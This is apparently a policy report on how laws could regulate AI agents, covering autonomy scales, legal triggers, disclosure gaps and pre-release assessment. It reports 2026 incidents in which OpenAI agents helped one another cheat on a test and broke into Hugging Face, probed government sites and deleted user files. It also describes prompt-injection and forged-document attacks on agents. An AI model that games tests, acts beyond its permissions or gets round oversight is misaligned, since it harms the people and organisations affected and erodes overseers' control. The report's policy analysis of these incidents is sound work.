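The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent operates at a particular level of autonomy and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests and grant the certificate if the results supported the case. Otherwise, it would ask for a revised agent or a better case.

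To measure user involvement, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a person or another AI stands by while the agent attempts a set of tasks. The agent gets no help in the first round. If it reaches a chosen success rate, the testers place it at Level 5. If it falls short, the helper can approve or reject its actions in the second round, advise it in the third, and so on until it succeeds. The testers then assign a level based on a record of the help. Placing an agent at Level 1 could take five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect.

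Using a success rate to assign autonomy levels creates a problem for legal use. Suppose the testers require a rate of 95%. One refund agent handles 97% of cases correctly without help, so they place it at Level 5. Another handles 90% correctly alone and 96% when a person approves its refunds, so they place it at Level 4. If a retailer ran both without supervision, the Level 4 agent would make mistakes more than three times as often, yet a duty that applied only at Level 5 might not cover it.

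The test measures how much help an agent needs to do well, but legal purposes would require measuring how much supervision it actually gets. An issuer could check this more directly by leaving the agent's requests for approval unanswered. If the agent cannot pay a refund until a person responds, it does depend on approval, however capable the model is.

Certificates would also need frequent renewal. Feng and colleagues point out that a new tool or a different working environment can invalidate a certificate, though the issuer could review minor changes faster. If 1,000 retailers each added one tool a month, the issuer would receive 12,000 applications a year. Feng and colleagues expect the developer to apply, but the developer may not know which tools its customers have added. It would be better for the law to require whichever company makes the change to apply.

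### Scales that do not match

Lassiter and Bent's September 2026 survey compares several scales of autonomy and shows that the same word can mean different things on different scales. On a 2023 scale by Morris and colleagues, "consultant" describes a Level 2 system that helps when a person asks, but on Feng and colleagues' scale it describes the human user of a Level 3 agent.

The level numbers also differ between scales. When Staufer and colleagues chose products for their index, they treated the third level of one five-level scale as equivalent to the second level of Feng and colleagues' five-level scale. A statute can avoid this confusion by describing the agents it covers in words instead of by level number.

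A more serious problem is that the scales can rank the same agent very differently. Suppose a refund agent investigates each claim, decides what to pay and then waits for a person's approval. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) would call this "low-action autonomy", the second lowest of its four levels, because nothing happens without approval. Feng and colleagues would probably put it at Level 4, the second highest of their five, because the person only approves. The OECD's scale is better suited to a law on harmful actions, while Feng and colleagues' scale is a better indicator of whether the person still understands the work.

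Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of autonomy rely on tests of capability. One of their examples is the scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel adapted from the levels used for self-driving cars. The scale runs from systems that can do one automated task, with a person directly overseeing everything else, to systems that can do every task without oversight. If a retailer required a very capable agent to ask permission for every refund, the agent's level on such a scale might not fall, because it could still do the work alone.

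Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's efficacy, the complexity of its goals and its generality, as well as its autonomy. Generality ranges from a single specialty to every kind of human cognitive work. Together, the four ratings form an "agentic profile". The refund agent might rate high on autonomy and low on generality, while an office agent that checks with its user might be the reverse.

A profile would help someone writing an impact assessment because it shows where to look for problems. It would be awkward as a legal trigger because legislators would have to decide which combinations of ratings to cover. Autonomy and generality have five levels each, which makes 25 combinations even without the other two ratings.

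### Four triggers compared

Three invented agents show how much the choice of trigger matters:

- A refund agent pays claims of up to €500 without approval. Its model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train.
- A recruitment agent built on the same model ranks job applicants. A recruiter reads the applications, makes every decision and sends every message.
- A coding agent at an AI company can run code on the company's servers. It works alongside a programmer by day and alone at night. Its model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

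| Trigger | Refund agent | Recruitment agent | Coding agent | Where to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy at Level 4 or 5 | Catches | Misses | Catches at night only | Agent's settings and logs |
| Training above 10^26 operations | Misses | Misses | Catches | Model developer's records |
| Intended use on the EU's high-risk list | Misses | Catches | Misses | Supplier's documents and the deployer's actual use |
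| Permission to move money, delete data or run code | Catches | Misses | Catches | Payment, file and server accounts |

None of the triggers covers all three agents. The autonomy trigger misses the recruitment agent because a person makes the decisions, although the agent's ranking may influence thousands of them. A test based on intended use covers the recruitment agent because of that influence, but misses an agent that could empty the retailer's account.

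The compute trigger is precise, but the retailer cannot apply it without asking the model's developer. The refund agent's legal status could also change while its tools and payment limits stayed the same, because the agent would meet the trigger if the supplier replaced its model with one that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train.

Permissions are the easiest to check in advance. The retailer can see in its payment system whether the agent has authority to pay, and a regulator can inspect the same record. But a trigger based only on tools would share a weakness of the Autonomy Passport, because it would apply to the coding agent even while a programmer approved every command.

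The list of permissions would need careful drafting. An agent that controls a web browser with a saved bank card can buy things without a payment tool. A company could also have one agent decide on refunds and another pay them, then claim that the first agent had no power to pay.

The best test would probably combine permissions with autonomy and apply to each kind of action. The test could be whether an agent can move money, delete data or run code without a person approving that action. This would cover the refund agent and the coding agent at night, but not an agent that can use only a calculator. A company could answer from its list of tools without deciding whether its agent was a collaborator or a consultant. The test still wouldn't cover the recruitment agent, so it would have to supplement laws based on use, not replace them.

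### Why time horizons are a poor substitute

A model's time horizon, a widely cited number, might seem to offer a simpler threshold. It is the length of task that the model is expected to complete half the time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, length means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the AI spends on it. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, then runs an agent on each task, usually six times. It fits a curve relating the agent's success to the human time, and the time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

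Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose a law passed in November 2026 applied to any agent whose model had a time horizon of at least 100 hours. That is 3.7 times the current maximum, or 1.89 doublings. If the maximum doubled every 3.6 months, the best public model would reach the threshold in about 6.8 months, in June 2027. A year after the law passed, at the same pace, the best model would be at about 270 hours, and many of its competitors would probably have passed 100 hours too. Even if the maximum doubled only every 196 days, the pace METR (2026) measured for 2019 to 2025, the best model would pass the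 threshold in just over a year.

A fixed threshold would therefore soon cover most leading models. That might be acceptable for a duty on the few companies that develop them, but a duty on deployers would apply to every retailer whose refund agent ran on such a model. Legislators could let the threshold rise with the technology, for example by setting it at half the best model's time horizon, but companies would then find it harder to know in advance whether the law covered them. A dangerous model could also fall outside the law merely because a competitor had released a better one.

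The measurements are also too uncertain to settle close cases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every method tried. The time horizons were less certain. If the estimates of human working time were all wrong by about as much as individual people differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a similar error in the latest figure, the true value could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. At the current pace, an error of that size would shift the date when a model crossed a threshold by more than four months either way.

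Equal multiples of an AI system's time horizon don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If a law set tiers at 1, 10 and 100 hours, legislators would have to check whether the steps between them represented similar gains in ability.

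A regulator would also need to measure reliability well above 50%, since a refund agent that failed half the time would be unacceptable. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% time horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of task lengths, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

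The main problem with time horizons is that they measure what a model can do, not how much freedom a company has given it, and better measurement would not solve this. METR states that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. A time horizon also doesn't add up separate tasks, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. An agent settling refund claims that would each take a person five minutes is doing five-minute tasks, even if it settles 4,000 a day with nobody watching. A model with a 27-hour time horizon, on the other hand, may be helping a programmer who reads every line of its code before running it.

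A time horizon could still have a limited legal use. It indicates how difficult a software task a model might complete without supervision, which is useful to know before letting it work that way. It would therefore make sense as one item in a developer's capability disclosure, along with the tasks used to measure it and the margin of error.

### When a setting changes the level

Many agents operate at more than one level of autonomy. The coding agent in the comparison changes level every evening, and Claude Code's default level changed when Anthropic made auto mode standard. A law that classified agents only at release would soon misclassify many of them.

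Feng and colleagues' certificates deal with part of this problem because they state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. If a developer offers a setting that lets the agent run alone, it has to seek a certificate for that setting. But if deployers' duties depended on the same maximum, a hospital that locked its agent into asking for approval would have the same duties as a retailer that let its agent run unsupervised, and would get no legal benefit from being careful.

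Dividing the duty would be fairer. The developer would disclose every level that its product allows, and each deployer would assess the highest level that it permits. An organisation that wanted to stay below the trigger would have to disable the higher settings so that its staff could not switch them on. The regulator could check the administrator's settings and the log of changes. This would work for companies but not for someone running an agent at home, who is usually both administrator and user.

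### Approval in name only

A company could also avoid an autonomy trigger by adding a person who approves everything. Suppose the retailer hires one employee to click "approve" on all 4,000 refund decisions in an eight-hour day. Every payment would formally have human approval, but the employee would have only 7.2 seconds for each decision, too little time to review it properly.

Feng and colleagues recognise this weakness. They conclude that a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own poses similar risks to a Level 4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. They also worry that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention to gradually win approval for riskier actions.

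The definition of a user leaves a larger loophole because it includes AIs as well as people. That makes sense for describing systems in which agents give each other work, but a retailer could have a second AI approve the refund agent's payments and call the arrangement Level 4, although no person was involved. A statute would have to require a human approver.

Counting approvals would make the problem worse. Lassiter and Bent's survey includes the human intervention rate, the share of tasks in which a supervisor has to step in, and manual approval counts as stepping in. The employee with 7.2 seconds per refund would score 100%, far higher than a supervisor who let safe refunds through automatically and spent ten minutes on each suspicious one.

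California's privacy rules don't count a reviewer who approves everything unread as human involvement, but they leave each business to judge whether its reviewers are paying attention. A regulator could check this by requiring companies to mix known errors into real cases, as suggested earlier for impact assessments. If the retailer planted 50 wrongful refunds over a month and the employee approved 45 of them, the regulator could treat the agent as acting alone. An outside auditor should choose the planted cases, because the retailer would have a reason to make them obvious.

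This would make nominal approval expensive enough to discourage many companies. A retailer that wanted to stay below the trigger would need enough reviewers to catch most of the planted errors, which would give customers real protection. Otherwise, it could stop claiming human oversight and write the impact assessment.

### Who would set the tests

A law can also fail because its central terms have no agreed meaning. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) makes this objection to the federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The proposal would require companies to evaluate severe risks, but Khan finds no agreed way to measure several of them, including loss of control and AI's ability to speed up its own development. The proposal doesn't define "severe risk" either. Khan compares this with a 2022 US law on reporting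 cyberattacks, which four years later still had no settled definition of a reportable incident.

Khan's argument applies more strongly to capability than to autonomy. A company can check its agent's settings to see whether the agent needs approval to make a payment, but no setting shows whether a model might escape human control. The objection is much stronger against a law based on numbered autonomy levels, because an official would have to judge whether a user was really a consultant or only an approver, and no public body has yet adopted a test for that.

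Khan warns that whoever defines a benchmark effectively decides what the law covers. Companies would have a strong interest in the details of an autonomy test, because a small change to the required success rate could move a popular product from Level 5 to Level 4. Government will need the companies' expertise to write the test, so Khan recommends published methods, independent checks and a final decision by the public body.

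Khan also criticises a rule in OpenAI's proposal that would let developers release a model if government evaluators missed their deadline. The rule would weaken the safeguard most when evaluators had the most work. An issuer with 12,000 certificate renewals a year could easily fall behind too. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. The retailer could then keep using the certified version of its refund agent and wait to switch on the new tool.

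Legislators could act before a complete scale of autonomy exists by first attaching duties to actions that a company and a regulator can already check, such as payments, deletions and running code without human approval. They could add duties based on autonomy levels later, once a public body had shown that different testers usually assign the same agent the same level.

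## How much agent developers disclose without being required to

A disclosure law would add little if AI companies already published what customers, regulators and the public need to know about their agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index (Staufer et al., February 2026), the most detailed check so far, found that companies publish a good deal about what their agents are for and how they work, but much less about whether the agents are safe. A few of the largest developers have published more since then.

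### How the Index works

Staufer and colleagues used AI research tools to find 95 candidate products, then narrowed the list to 30. Each product had to act with some independence, and the public had to be able to use it for general tasks without programming. It also had to meet at least one measure of importance: at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that belonged to one of several industry groups.

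Seven researchers filled in 45 fields for each product, or 1,350 in all, each taking a category of fields across the products. The fields covered the product, the company, the technology, the agent's autonomy, how it interacts with websites and other software, and its safety. The researchers relied on public documents, demos and accounts they could open themselves, and did not test how the agents behaved. At least one other researcher reviewed every entry, and the team settled 37 disagreements by discussion. The team then used an AI model to search for errors, and a person checked the results.

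On 12 December 2025, the team sent the companies its draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% replied in some form, but only four of 30 made substantive comments. The deadline fell just after the Christmas holidays, so companies that didn't reply may not have agreed with their entries. Still, every company had a chance to point out documents the researchers had missed.

### What was missing

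The researchers found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields (17%). Most of the gaps were in safety, where 135 of 240 fields (56%) were empty, compared with about 8% of the other fields.

Developers published capability test scores for nine of the 30 agents, but results from their own safety tests for only five. For 23 agents, the researchers found no information about testing by outsiders. Company-wide safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, were more common and covered fifteen agents, but they may contain very little about a particular product.

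Only four agents had safety evaluations of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Even that count may be too high, because the Index's entry for Claude Code cites the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the agent can run on. It cites the card because it has a section on the misuse of agents. A start-up that built an agent on the same model would probably not have received credit for the same card.

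| Type of agent | Products | Usual autonomy on Feng and colleagues' scale | Safety fields with nothing public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | Mostly Levels 1 to 3 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | Levels 4 and 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Enterprise | 13 | Levels 1 and 2 while a business sets the agent up; often 3 to 5 once it runs | 69 of 104 (66%) |

The products that act most independently therefore tend to come with the least safety information, which helps the case for an autonomy trigger. But autonomy may not be the cause. Many of the chat agents come from large AI companies that already write system cards for their models, while many of the enterprise products come from business software companies that don't.

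### Three products compared

ChatGPT Agent works in a virtual computer that OpenAI hosts, and asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying. Its system card, *ChatGPT agent*, reports tests of the agent with its tools. In one test, OpenAI measured the agent's factual accuracy on about 4,000 questions with web browsing on, and compared it with an earlier model that could also browse. ChatGPT Agent was the only product in the Index that cryptographically signed its requests to websites, so that a site could verify where they came from.

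Perplexity's Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent, works without asking for approval once the user has given it a task. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation, outside testing or benchmark scores for Comet. Perplexity had published research on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads, but no results for Comet itself. Comet's users learned of its weakness to this attack from outside researchers, who showed in 2025 that a malicious web page could get Comet to treat its text as commands.

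HubSpot's Breeze lets businesses build agents from templates to work on their customer records. Each action needs approval unless the business turns that setting off. HubSpot lists its compliance certificates and names a security firm that tried to break into the product, but doesn't disclose the firm's method or results. None of this would help a retailer estimate how often an agent would change the wrong customer's record.

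### What an empty field means

An empty field means that the researchers found no public document. The company may have run thorough tests and kept them private, or it may have run none. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, so a blank there could mean that there were none. The researchers list incidents or reported concerns for eight agents, which leaves at most 22 blanks of this kind. At least 113 of the other 210 safety entries are also empty, so the incident blanks don't explain the result.

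A completed field can also contain little useful information. The average entry is 14 words long, and the Index records whether information exists more than how good it is.

The Index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, which include some of the most powerful, and agents built for a single field such as law. It favours large companies and popular products, and the researchers may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Its data ends on 31 December 2025, before the agent breakouts and most of the system cards of 2026. No later edition has appeared, so it is unknown whether the overall figure of 135 has improved.

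### Other measurements

A broader index shows companies becoming less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 questions about how they build their models, what the models can do and who uses them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

Disclosure declined less than the fall in scores suggests. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team rewrote the questions and made several harder. It also scored four companies for the first time, including the two with the lowest scores. But some companies did stop publishing information. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

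The index also tests whether public pressure can replace a legal requirement. In 2024 the team asked companies to submit reports, and each company disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 questions. A year later, six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic, submitted no report, so the team collected the information itself. Five of the largest companies scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* attributes the differences mainly to how much each company chooses to care about transparency, and a company can change that choice at any time.

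Companies that sell mainly to businesses did best in Wan and colleagues' index, but enterprise agents did worst on safety in Staufer and colleagues' index. The results differ because the indexes cover different things. Only one of Wan and colleagues' 100 questions mentions agents, and it is about which technical protocols a model supports. IBM's near-perfect score is for its models, and Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop a running agent on watsonx, IBM's agent platform.

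In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) searched documents from 201 companies for terms related to agents. They then assessed 21 documents from Microsoft, which had unusually detailed ones, against 16 indicators of how a company makes society more or less able to cope with agents' failures.

Microsoft's coverage was strongest where safety also helps sales, as with security products and tools for controlling an agent's identity. It was weaker on fixed limits, emergency shutdown, compensation for people harmed and disclosure of incidents. The number of mentions was a poor guide to the strength of coverage. Risk thresholds produced more relevant passages than any other indicator, 25 out of 142, yet the researchers found few firm commitments about what Microsoft would refuse to do. These findings come from one company's public writing,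 which Simons and colleagues say can't represent the industry. But other companies that profit from agents have similar reasons to write this way.

### What system cards now say about agents

Leading developers disclose far more about agents in their system cards than one would expect from the Index's figures. In September 2026 OpenAI launched dots, agents that run continuously, each with its own cloud computer, and handle recurring work through email, Slack and text messages. On the same day it added an appendix about them to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

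In one test, OpenAI ran the agent 100 times, each time with 500 simulated emails, 166 of which were attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. In another test, OpenAI gave the agent a series of related tasks and often changed what it was allowed to do without telling it directly. With five tasks between the first and the last, OpenAI flagged 8.6% of the samples, mostly for moderate breaches such as an unrequested edit to a shared document. With ten, it flagged 19.7%. A business could use that result to decide how long to leave an agent on one job before starting afresh.

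The appendix is less informative about the agent's rules. Several tests depend on a "confirmation policy" that determines when a dot must ask its user, but OpenAI describes only parts of it. The section on safeguards summarizes an internal report that OpenAI has not published in full because some details could help attackers. According to the card, OpenAI protects its internal use of the model with encryption, monitoring and people who can stop a job, and it paused work that did not meet the new rules. The card does not specify how much work was paused.

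Anthropic's cards regularly include a section on agents. The card for Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, covers malicious use of its coding agent and prompt injection in coding, browsing and general computer use. A month later, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had improved most on prompt injection. The company also publishes some unflattering results. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it acknowledges that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

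These cards still leave out a lot. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on two earlier Claude models, notes that a lengthy system card omitted the models' size, architecture, training data and training methods. A retailer choosing a refund agent could manage without those details, but it would need error rates for its own kind of work.

Companies also choose when to publish. In 2025 Google released its safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model, which customers were already using, according to Kahn and Nolan in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. An AI governance expert called Google's report "meager".

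### Companies that build on other companies' models

Companies that build agents on someone else's model seem to disclose less about safety. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had the fullest reporting in Staufer and colleagues' index, and Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Most other companies outside China relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

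The pattern has exceptions. Moonshot AI trains its own models, yet its agent had information in only one safety field, the same as Manus. The Index also doesn't separate the pattern from the effects of company size or type of product.

Part of the gap may exist because agent developers believe the model's developer has already done the testing, although tests of a model reveal little about the finished agent. HubSpot can't inspect the OpenAI models that Breeze uses or foresee every way its customers will set up their agents.

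Developers who build agents on downloaded models may get even less safety information. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) finds that the safety information in open-weight models' cards depends more on who developed the model than on its popularity or technical features. Many cards warn that the model may produce harmful content but don't explain how it was tested or when its safeguards fail.

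### Promises that change quietly

A voluntary promise is useful to outsiders only if they can tell when it changes. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of AI companies' safety frameworks and checked whether each company's own account of a revision mentioned the changes. Zhu found that 30% of the important changes went unannounced. The figure rises to 64% under a stricter standard, which also counts changes where the company named the general topic but not what changed or in which direction.

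Three quarters of the changes that Zhu traced weakened or removed a commitment. Companies did not announce 70% of the weaker commitments, compared with 52% of the stronger ones. An AI system did the first round of coding, Zhu reviewed about a third of it line by line, and no second person coded the documents independently. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general pattern.

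The EU's code of practice and California's SB 53 already place duties on companies that revise their frameworks, but Zhu points out that neither requires a list of every changed commitment. A company can justify a revision in general terms and leave readers to find the changes themselves. Anthropic has published marked-up versions of recent revisions to its main framework, which show every change in the text, so companies can show their changes with little effort.

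### Why companies stay silent

None of these studies asked companies why they publish so little, so most of the explanations are inferences. Competition is probably one reason, since a company that admits its agent's faults can look worse than a rival that stays silent. A mandate would remove most of this problem by requiring every company to run the same test and publish the results. Companies would still want to protect trade secrets, though that is a weak reason to withhold error rates.

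OpenAI's stated reason for withholding information is security. A law can't remove that concern, but it can change who decides what to withhold. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests that companies could remove sensitive details or restrict the riskiest reports to a few readers. A regulator who saw the full version could check whether the withheld material would help an attacker or only embarrass the company.

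Fear of liability is harder to deal with, because customers who lose money can use a company's published warnings against the company. Microsoft's weak coverage of incidents and compensation fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. A mandate would force companies to publish something, but their lawyers would have good reason to keep it vague. Legislators could bar courts from treating an honest report as an admission of fault, while leaving the company liable for the harm.

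The lack of an agreed format is the easiest obstacle to remove. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) wanted a standard agent card. It would be much like the one Chan and colleagues describe, but would add the agent's autonomy level, a risk assessment and evidence that the agent has no more access than it needs. A regulator could prescribe such a card. This would make agents easier to compare, but *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns that developers may present complete paperwork as proof of good testing.

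Some companies may also have no results to disclose because they have never tested their agents with the tools their customers use. The law would then have to require the tests as well as publication of the results.

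## Whether an assessment made before release can foresee what an agent will do

Requiring companies to test agents before release would achieve little if the results did not predict how the agents behave afterwards. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the EU AI Act treats AI as finished products. They think its assumption that systems have clear boundaries and fairly stable risks may work for much conventional AI but becomes brittle when applied to agents.

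Suppose the retailer assesses its refund agent in January. By June, the agent has stored notes on thousands of claims, its supplier has added a tool for tracking parcels, and some customers send their own shopping agents to argue for refunds. The refund agent's purpose has not changed, but it may now treat the same claim differently.

How much an assessment needs to foresee depends on its purpose. A forecast of exactly what the agent will do could be out of date within weeks, while a list of what the agent can access, and the worst it could do with that access, might last much longer.

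### An agent in charge of a shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI, began the vending machine experiment mentioned earlier, letting Claude run a small office shop for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email suppliers, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and change prices. Its task was to make a profit, but it lost money.

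A careful assessor could have predicted some of the failures. For example, after an employee questioned its discounts, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days. Other failures would have been hard to predict. On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation with a person who did not exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic had the agent's messages and notes but could not work out exactly what triggered the episode.

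In the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic used newer models and better tools, added a second agent as chief executive, and told Claudius to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Loss-making weeks became rare, which is good evidence that testing an agent and fixing its faults can work.

The chief executive agent probably helped less. Discounts fell by about 80% after its introduction, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots, so an assessment that treated it as an independent safeguard would have overestimated its value.

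The second phase also produced new kinds of mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for less than California's minimum wage. Anthropic concluded that agents' behavior in the real world is very hard to forecast, and that simulations help only up to a point.

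By then Anthropic's employees were losing interest in tricking the agent, Claudius, so the company invited the Wall Street Journal to try. A person approved orders at first, but later Claudius could spend up to $80 per order on its own, and about 70 staff could message it, according to a Futurism article quoted in Briefly's *Anthropic's Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, according to the Journal's account, which To Vima republished. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that journalists also forged a board resolution, which both agents accepted.

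Anyone who had read about the first phase knew that the agent gave in to persistent customers. An assessor could have predicted that customers would talk it into giving away stock, but might not have foreseen a forged resolution. The assessor would also have needed to examine the $80 spending limit. The PlayStation 5 that the agent gave away costs several times that much, so presumably a person approved the purchase.

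These were informal trials of models that Anthropic has since replaced, and many of the customers were trying to cause trouble. The trials show some ways an agent can fail, but they are weak evidence of how often a current refund agent would fail.

### Agents that reached beyond their tests

The incidents of 2026 involved much more capable models, and the organisations involved had not agreed to take part. The largest incident was the intrusion at Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been working separately helped one another cheat on a test, and about 700 of them took part in the intrusion.

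Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know at first which model was responsible. OpenAI's security team received an alert on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed the connection on 21 July. OpenAI (2026) initially blamed GPT-5.6 Sol and a "pre-release model". A week later, it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

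OpenAI had earlier warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) acknowledges that in late May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious this was, and testing resumed.

OpenAI's later analysis suggests that an assessment of its public product would have revealed little about how the models would behave in these tests. Adding the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI ran the tests without those protections to measure what the models could do. Its system for monitoring agents' reasoning was also not running during the tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, but this may be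 too optimistic because the company had improved its monitors with the benefit of hindsight.

The difficulty of the tasks also mattered. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. An assessor should therefore find out what an agent does when it cannot succeed. For example, the assessor might test how the refund agent responds to a customer who demands a payment that the policy forbids.

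Other cases became public in September, some through outsiders. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a long-dormant German wiki. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the episode for weeks without telling the public.

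On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used US government websites in unexpected ways. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that the agents took public information from two Securities and Exchange Commission sites and data from the Census Bureau. OpenAI found no sign that the agents had entered accounts or changed anything at the Commission. The same day, the research lab Transluce reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. The department found no evidence of any effect.

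| Incident | Who made it public | OpenAI's first public statement |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, 16 July | 21 July |
| Posts on the German wiki | Outside researchers, 4 September | 5 September |
| Securities and Exchange Commission and Census Bureau data | OpenAI, 25 September | 25 September |
| Attempt on a Department of Education site | Transluce, 25 September | 25 September, that it was reviewing Transluce's report |

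Of these cases, breaking into a company is far more serious than reading a public web page. Transluce also found other activity on government sites, some of which it could not clearly attribute to OpenAI.

Other developers besides OpenAI have had this problem. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Google model accessed the systems of three real companies during a security test, and that Anthropic has disclosed similar incidents. Agents also took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose job is to test advanced models. Scientific American reports that the actions were more severe than the institute had anticipated. If specialists can misjudge their own test, a retailer will probably be less able to foresee what an agent will do.

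Nobody knows how common such behaviour is. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* draws 24 cases from public material, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards. That probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how badly its agents behave.

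Foreseeing a risk does not always prevent it. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and whole databases without their consent. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of risks beforehand. Users who read the warning could have restricted the agent's access or made backups, but the warning did not limit what the agent could do.

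### Duties that begin at release

The Autonomy Passport and Warner's 21-day testing period would never have applied to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never planned to release it. Internal work carries risks too. *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents* notes that OpenAI published a report on another model that had misbehaved during internal use on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its role at Hugging Face.

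A duty to assess could instead begin when a developer first gives a model tools that might affect something outside the test. A large developer may run thousands of tests, too many to assess each one fully, so it could write one assessment for each testing environment. This would cover the environment's connections to other systems, its monitoring and the people who can stop a run. The developer would update it before running a much more capable model there.

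Some laws and proposals already cover what happens inside companies, including SB 53's reports on internal use and the quarterly filings that ARI wants. These would inform the government of risks earlier, but only those that the developer recognised. A summary written in June 2026 might have described OpenAI's tests as isolated from the internet, because its writers might not have heard what another team saw in May.

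### The EU's research exemption

The EU's rules for the most capable models apply during development as well as at release, but Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it goes on the market or into service. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

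The argument for applying the exemption is that the incidents happened during internal tests, and OpenAI did not intend to sell the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. If the exemption did not cover such tests, a company might have to meet the Act's duties for every prototype it tried.

There are at least three replies:

- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents reached real companies. This is probably the weakest reply, because the Act has in mind planned trials outside a laboratory, not a laboratory test that gets out of control.
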